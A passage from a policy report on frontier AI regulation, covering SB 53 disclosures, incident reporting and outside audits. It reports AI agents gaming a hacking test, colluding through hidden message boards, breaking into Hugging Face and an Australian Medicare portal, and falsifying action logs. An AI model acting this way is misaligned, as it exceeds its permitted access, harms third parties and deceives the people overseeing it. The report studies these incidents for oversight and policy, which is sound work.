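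Requiring approval could also protect established companies. Larkfield's larger competitors could spread the cost of a safety case over more customers, and they would employ former regulators who knew what the agency wanted to see. Limiting the rule to companies that spend $10 billion a year would spare start-ups, but it would also exempt Larkfield. Government testers could catch lenient auditors by repeating some of their work. A public committee could loosen standards as well as tighten them, so that large companies couldn't use outdated requirements to keep rivals out.

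Delay has a cost that opponents can estimate more easily than the risk. If Larkfield's model brings $5 billion in benefits a year, a 30-day review like the one in the American AI Security Act would cost about

$5 billion × 30/365 ≈ $410 million.

With a 1 in 1,000 chance of $500 billion in damage, the expected loss is $500 million, so the review would have to remove about 82 percent of the risk to be worth the wait. If the chance were 1 in 100, removing 8 percent would be enough. The more likely people think a catastrophe is, the more worthwhile the review will therefore seem to them, even if they agree about everything else.

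The loss from delay would be smaller than calculated if the regulator can review the model while the developer is still testing it, since the model would not have been on sale during those weeks anyway. The loss would be larger if defenders need the model urgently, for example to find flaws in hospital software before an attacker does. A regulator could reduce that loss by letting selected defenders use the model during the review, much as Trump's June order lets trusted partners do.

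## Whether published disclosures tell outsiders enough

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its first year is the best evidence so far on whether publication lets outsiders hold developers to their commitments. Outsiders could find most of the frameworks, but they had more trouble telling when a company had weakened or broken a commitment. They usually learned about accidents only when a company chose to tell them.

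### Frameworks in the first year

The largest American developers had little trouble publishing safety frameworks because they had already done so voluntarily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one before California's SB 53 applied, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies the law would cover were "basically already doing these things."

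Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework, before the law took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to the news site TensorFeed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was already public and could have met the requirement until then, so the company was not necessarily late.

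When a company has both a voluntary safety policy and a framework published under SB 53, outsiders have to work out which promises the law enforces. SB 53 requires the company to follow the framework. If the company broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy, the state could still argue that it had misled the public, but the case would probably be harder to win. California also doesn't require developers to register, so outsiders have no official list that would help them spot a company that published late or not at all.

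Changes to the published documents are harder to follow than the documents themselves. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act, or how firm the commitment was. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment.

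Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each change. For 64 percent of material changes, the account didn't make clear what had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, it didn't even mention the general kind of commitment involved. On the first, stricter test, companies left out 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Companies also altered the text of nine files without giving them a new version label or address.

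Many of these revisions came before SB 53 applied, so the figures describe developers' habits, not violations of the law. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Repeated runs gave similar results, but another reader might classify some changes differently.

Suppose Larkfield raised the threshold on its biology test from 70 to 80 percent and wrote that it had "updated its thresholds in light of experience". That would arguably count as a justification, yet a reader who hadn't saved the old version wouldn't know the new one was weaker. A marked-up copy would show the change. Anthropic has published one for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. But for its Frontier Compliance Framework, it published a list of changes across four versions and withdrew the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the list.

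### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had written in its report on the model that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. It applied that classification without definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI had released a model without these safeguards.

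OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

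Outsiders noticed the possible breach within days by comparing two public documents, which is how supporters expect disclosure to work. But they couldn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI had based its conclusion about autonomy on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. OpenAI also published its narrower reading of the framework only when it released the model, so outsiders couldn't object beforehand.

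Nolan reported that the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which can choose and change its own plan as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

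### What the gradings measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about one flagship model each. The 100-point index covers how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*).

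Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency, down significantly from the year before. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14, and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduced those risks, according to Stanford HAI. The average may have fallen partly because the researchers graded a different set of companies.

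The index measures how much companies publish rather than how safe they are, so a company could earn points by publishing an alarming test result, while a careful company that published little would score badly. The index also covers subjects that SB 53 leaves out, such as environmental impact, so a company could comply with the law and still get a low score. Since this edition came out in December 2025, it can serve as a baseline for later years but can't show what the law achieved.

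The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to grading safety. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including how their models performed on safety tests and how the companies responded to serious incidents. The experts used public material up to June 3, 2026, and survey answers from five of the companies.

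| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The experts found specific weaknesses in the frameworks. xAI had no procedure connecting a breached danger threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Outsiders could hardly have made these useful findings if the companies had kept their frameworks private.

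A good grade for a framework doesn't show that staff follow it. OpenAI led the index's section on risk assessment, though with only a C+, partly because it tested for more dangers and used more outside testers. About two weeks after the cutoff for the experts' evidence, one of its agents broke into an Australian government website. A company that tests more agents has more chances to lose control of one, so the break-in doesn't prove the grade was wrong.

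The grades also show little sign of improvement from SB 53 in its first months. All five American companies in the table had published frameworks, while the experts urged the other four companies to publish full ones. METR's list already included all five American companies before the law applied, so this difference isn't evidence that the law worked. Between the two editions, Meta's overall grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and the other two American companies' grades stayed the same, but the institute also added two indicators, so small changes in grade don't mean much.

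Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law itself on similar grounds, arguing that it provides "disclosure of intent" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. The available gradings support that criticism because they are based largely on what companies choose to reveal, and none can show whether Larkfield ran its biology test before its engineers started using the model.

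### Accidents and the Medicare portal

Developers use a confidential portal to send California their reports of critical safety incidents and their summaries of risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state's first public summary of incidents wasn't due until January 2027, so in early December 2026 outsiders couldn't tell from official sources whether any company had ever reported an incident.

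The break-in by an OpenAI agent in Australia shows how much the reporting rules can miss. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the safeguards it normally puts on public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The portal held aggregated statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

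OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, during a review of earlier agent activity. The company emailed the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the break-in and 29 days after that internal record. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner.

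None of the three state laws would clearly have required a report, even if all of them had been in force. The table counts each deadline from August 12, but a deadline could have fallen earlier if OpenAI knew about the break-in before then.

| Rule | Would it cover the break-in? | When a report would be due |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt | No duty; August 27 if it had qualified |
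| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Almost certainly not, for the same reason | No duty; August 15 if it had qualified |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably, as a loss of control | August 15 |
| California expert panel's proposal, November 2026 | Probably, depending on the final wording | August 14 |

Before anyone is hurt, the states cover only incidents in which a model deceives its developer. Albanese said the agent had found a way past the blocks it met, but those blocks belonged to the Australian government. The break-in would have qualified only if OpenAI had evidence that the agent had deceived OpenAI itself, and published accounts don't describe any.

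KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face attack. It reported that SB 53 also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower, applying only to deception in a test designed to provoke it. The main obstacle in both cases was the requirement for death, injury or a catastrophe.

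That requirement fits poorly with the law's purpose. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) says in its findings that timely reporting is "essential" so that the authorities learn of "ongoing and emerging risks". An agent that breaks into a government server on its own initiative is a good example of an emerging risk, whether or not it finds anything valuable there.

In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, his expert panel recommended widening reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

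A wider definition needs a limit, because OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs and officials would learn little from a report every time an agent tried to open a locked page. Legislators could require reports only when an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system. That would cover the Medicare break-in but not the failed attempt before it.

Even a prompt report to American officials might not have reached Australia, because neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act's incident clause requires developers to tell victims. Fortune reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to add that requirement on August 21, 2026. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare break-in for at least nine days, and it took another 20 days to notify the Australians.

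The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not look at it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. A reporting deadline helps only if the report goes to people who are ready to act on it. Still, Australia's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion, so without the email the government might never have learned of it.

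There may be many similar cases. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the California Attorney General's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. SB 53 did not require a report of any of these incidents unless it injured somebody or met the test for deception.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

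Disclosure could make companies more careful by exposing them to lawsuits over broken promises. California's November 16, 2026 suit against OpenAI, brought under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, shows that this threat extends beyond SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

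There is less evidence that the threat has changed companies' behavior. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, but it began before Bonta sued, and the Hugging Face attack itself is the more likely reason. Legal pressure hasn't produced full disclosure either. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that a subpoena in September didn't get Bonta detailed answers about the other incidents. According to his complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

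Legal risk can also discourage disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a rule on disclosing training data if complying would expose it to heavier penalties under copyright or privacy law. The same reasoning could apply to safety tests, because people harmed by an AI system could use published results as evidence in court.

Customers, insurers and staff could also put pressure on companies. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer the developer that explains its safeguards. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers some support for this idea. On questions about how companies build their models, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine. Business customers may be asking harder questions than the public does. But four companies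 are a small sample, and they may have less to lose by being open. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depended mainly on each company's own priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. The scores also measure openness, so they don't show that customers made any model safer.

An insurer could likewise charge Larkfield more if its framework had no measurable thresholds, though that argument is still theoretical. Staff have had a more visible effect. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed with him. But their concern came from working in the industry, and they didn't need a published framework to form it. A framework is more useful to an employee who sees the company breaking a specific promise, because SB 53 protects staff who report such a violation. Newsom's panel wants to extend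 that protection to contractors and former employees.

The rules could also backfire if companies protect themselves by promising less, for example by replacing "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing". Two findings fit this prediction. Zhu found that three quarters of changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line.

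But competition, rather than the law, could explain those retreats. Some of the companies tied their new pledges to what their rivals do, which suggests they worried about falling behind. The institute also found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind, for example, added sections on misaligned models and on risks from internal use. The law may therefore have encouraged companies to discuss more risks while making them more cautious about what they promised. To separate the law's effect from that of competition, researchers would need to compare revisions before and after January 2026, and developers that SB 53 covers with those it doesn't.

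## Whether outside auditors can find serious failings

Outsiders could not tell from published documents how OpenAI lost control of its agents, or whether Larkfield ran its biology test on time. An auditor with access to internal records might find out. Developers have only occasionally given outsiders such access, most notably after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The much longer experience of audits in other industries suggests that an auditor's findings depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

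### The attack on Hugging Face

From July 7, 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. To see how far the agents could go, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products, Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

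The test had a serious flaw. By its designers' own estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed:

1. On July 8 an agent found that it could leave messages for other agents in Artifactory, a store from which OpenAI's agents download software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another.
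2. Within hours, agents on this message board worked out how the test generates its flags. They could now produce the right flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating.
3. Agents organised large projects to fool the scoring program. Some searched for a way into Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked.
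4. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet.
5. On July 11 the same agent found that it could upload a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server hand over unrelated data. Hundreds of agents joined in, and by the afternoon one of them was running its own code on the company's servers.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Many of the runs ended on July 12, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

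### What the investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both nonprofits. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

| Subject | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board |
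| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| The main model | No access; OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |
| Period | June 26 to July 13, though the agents' misuse of message boards began in May and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13 |
| OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes | Out of scope |
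| Publication | The investigators wrote the report; OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

Even with these limits, Wijk and colleagues corrected an important part of OpenAI's account. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. The researchers found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Better protection for the answers might therefore not have prevented the attack.

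The investigators also found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. All the false entries the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests of the method, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A compliance auditor who checks Larkfield's dates against its system logs may now have to consider whether a model altered the logs, as well as whether a manager or engineer did.

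Access to the agents' reasoning made a large difference. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes what a separate group found using only public traces. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on websites including an obscure German-language wiki. The group could see that the agents were sharing answers and ways around their restrictions, but it could not tell whether they were in training or in a test, and it had to guess at their motives.

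On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a nearly complete set only on the third visit. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. If they had stopped after two days as planned, they would have published a less accurate account.

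Wijk and colleagues could read the transcripts only in OpenAI's offices, and the Illinois act lets a developer impose the same restriction on its auditor. However, an Illinois auditor would have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, while Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI to agree to their requests.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous". In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was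 deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would have reduced the risk of undetected lying, though OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines could have kept the transcripts within the company, but its results might have been less accurate.

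The most important gap in scope concerned OpenAI's own conduct. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists the warnings that OpenAI missed. An internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Another team found related evidence on June 27, and an outage on the message board set off a security incident on July 5. OpenAI did not work out what was happening until about a week after the July 11 attack.

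The public knows about these warnings mainly because OpenAI disclosed them in its report. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine why nobody acted sooner or whether the planned fixes would work. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, as saying the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

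An auditor under the Illinois act would have had to assess OpenAI's internal controls, but would not have had to study the agents' behaviour. She could have asked who received the June 27 evidence and whether that person had the authority to stop the tests. But because the audit is yearly, she might not have asked until months after the attack. She would also have had less to report if OpenAI's framework had never promised to isolate agents during tests.

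Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would monitor a very large developer continuously, so it could have learned of the evidence between June 27 and July 11. But it would still have had to recognise what the evidence meant, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do.

### Access that depends on goodwill

The investigators took no fee but still had a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied. They wrote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The Illinois ban on financial interests would therefore not be enough to make an auditor independent if the auditor needed the company's permission to get in. The legal duty to undergo an audit would help more, because a company that refused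 to admit any auditor would be breaking the law.

Anthropic gave METR broader access later in 2026. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The data included test scores for unreleased models and the amount of computing power used in training. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it was too sensitive.

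METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's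 indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

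A reader of the public report could not have discovered this difference. Under the Illinois act, an auditor who found it would have to consider whether the public wording was materially misleading. She might decide it was not, since Anthropic's central estimate was below two. Even then, the company would have had to explain to her why it left out its doubts.

The public still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development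 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

His argument is a good reason to keep such details from competitors, but not from government officials bound to secrecy. Federal officials would apparently get the unredacted audit report under the FRONTIER Act, while Illinois officials would often know no more than the public.

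On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators who stayed for months would have time to learn how a company works, which Wijk and colleagues lacked at OpenAI.

McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this commitment and had begun well before it, so it doesn't count as a first result. No findings from an embedded evaluator appear to have been published by early December. The commitments are also voluntary, so each company can decide which evaluators to admit, what they may see and when they must leave.

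### The pollution trial in Gujarat

Audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

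- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors therefore missed or concealed at least 52 of every 59 violators. Many reports gave readings just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were inventing acceptable numbers rather than making random mistakes.

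With the changes, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced it most. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the trial can't show exactly how much each one contributed.

Under both Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay the auditor, which was the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. Both measures forbid fees that depend on the result, but the auditor could still fear losing the client. The FRONTIER Act has one feature that resembles the trial's reforms and that SB 315 lacks: the Under Secretary could order a second assessment to see whether another assessor reached the same result.

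The comparison works better for compliance audits than for adequacy assessments. A second auditor can check when Larkfield ran its biology test, much as the teams in Gujarat could measure a chimney again. But nobody can pay an IVO for accurately estimating a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, because nobody knows the true figure. Repeating a test of the model may not expose a mistake either, because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

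AI auditors may also care more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did. A firm that approved a developer shortly before a disaster would attract worldwide attention, while few people would hear about a false reading from one chimney. However, Gujarat's auditors reported false readings even though anyone who checked could easily expose them.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

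A law can also fail because companies never commission the audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must check every year whether the software treats people differently by sex, race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software.

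Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. The law requiring these reports and notices applies only if an employer's hiring software substantially helps or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that test. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or concluded that it was exempt.

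The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that New York City's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Under both SB 315 and the city's law, the company hires an outside auditor every year and publishes a summary, and a bad result does not by itself require the company to stop using the system. But SB 315 should make a missing audit much easier to notice, because it has numerical thresholds and a state register of developers, as the FRONTIER Act also would. If Larkfield published no audit report, officials could see its name on the register and ask why.

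Companies would still have some discretion. Larkfield can only choose which promises its auditor will check, whereas an employer in New York City can decide that its software falls outside the law.

### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies are closer to frontier developers in size and complexity than a factory in Gujarat is. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the law adds several protections:

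- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services connected with the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and may not do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The same organisation may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row.
- The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions.
- If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond to the recommendations.
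- The platform may remove confidential material from the public version but must send the complete report to regulators.

The auditor also has to judge both whether the platform kept its own promises and whether it met the Act's requirement to reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children's wellbeing, with reasonable and effective measures. An opinion on that requirement is partly an adequacy assessment, like the work of an IVO under the FRONTIER Act. Illinois does not require an assessment this broad. The auditor's access to premises and answers resembles that in the federal compliance audit. Illinois lacks both the limit on repeat appointments and the rule on other services.

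The first audit reports, many of them by large accounting firms, became public in late 2024. They listed each platform's duties in detail and included the auditor's opinion on them, but the audits probably did not uncover the most prominent violation so far. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate record of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened that investigation two years earlier and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, several months before the first audit reports were public.

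The audits may have led platforms to fix problems that never became public, so the case doesn't show that auditing was useless. But a regulator with its own investigators found these failings without waiting for an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and IVOs much of the work of finding problems, so their skill and independence would matter more than in Europe.

### Finding enough auditors

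An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand how the company trains and tests models, how it protects its computers, and how its managers make decisions. Few people know all of this, and the developers employ many of them. METR's staff took part in both of the deepest outside reviews of 2026, which suggests that the field is small. Brundage and colleagues call for the number of auditors to grow rapidly, and suggest that organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors so that no single firm has to employ every kind of expert.

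The number of companies to audit is also small. Suppose ten developers each needed a permanent team of ten specialists, and each specialist cost $500,000 a year including equipment and overheads. The whole system would need 100 people and would cost

10 × 10 × $500,000 = $50 million a year,

or $5 million per developer. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI could afford that. Hiring the people would be harder than paying for them, because the developers would compete for the same specialists and could offer them shares.

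Some rules that protect independence would make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. With a one-year wait, an engineer who left OpenAI could not immediately use what she knew to audit frontier developers. Legislators could instead bar her only from auditing OpenAI, but its competitors might object to showing their secrets to someone who had recently worked for a rival.

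### Changing who chooses and pays

Brundage and colleagues also want companies to disclose their financial ties to auditors, use standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and try payment systems that leave auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Under one such system, modeled on the reforms in Gujarat, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would use it to hire an auditor for each of them. Anthropic's suggestion that government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones is similar.

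Random assignment has drawbacks that mattered less in Gujarat. Measuring smoke from one chimney is much like measuring it from another, but AI developers build and test their models in different ways. A new auditor might spend months learning how Larkfield works, and Larkfield would have to reveal its secrets to another group each time the auditor changed. Assignments of about three years would reduce both problems, and the auditor still wouldn't need to please the company to win the next contract.

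Government would also have to set the fee. If it were too low, auditors would skip work, and if it were too high, developers would overpay, with no competition to bring the price down. Having a second team redo a fifth of the work in the $5 million example would cost each developer another $1 million a year. That might be the best-spent part of the money, because the first team would never know which of its findings the second team would check.

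Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act provides for random assignment or a common fund. The Under Secretary could move partway towards them through the federal conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. The Illinois legislature would probably have to amend SB 315, because it requires the developer to retain the auditor.

Yearly audits also need to be supplemented by investigations of emergencies. METR has proposed that developers systematically log cases in which their agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review those investigations, and would ask what drove the behaviour and how it arose in training. The last question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. The FRONTIER Act would allow extra assessments after an incident, but only of developers large enough to need an IVO.

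According to The Indian Express, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also guard their intellectual property. With a legal right to investigate, researchers would no longer have to worry about being invited back. But if every entry in the log could prompt an investigation, a developer might become slower to describe an event as an incident, so an auditor would also need to check what the company had left out.

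## What the rules cost smaller developers

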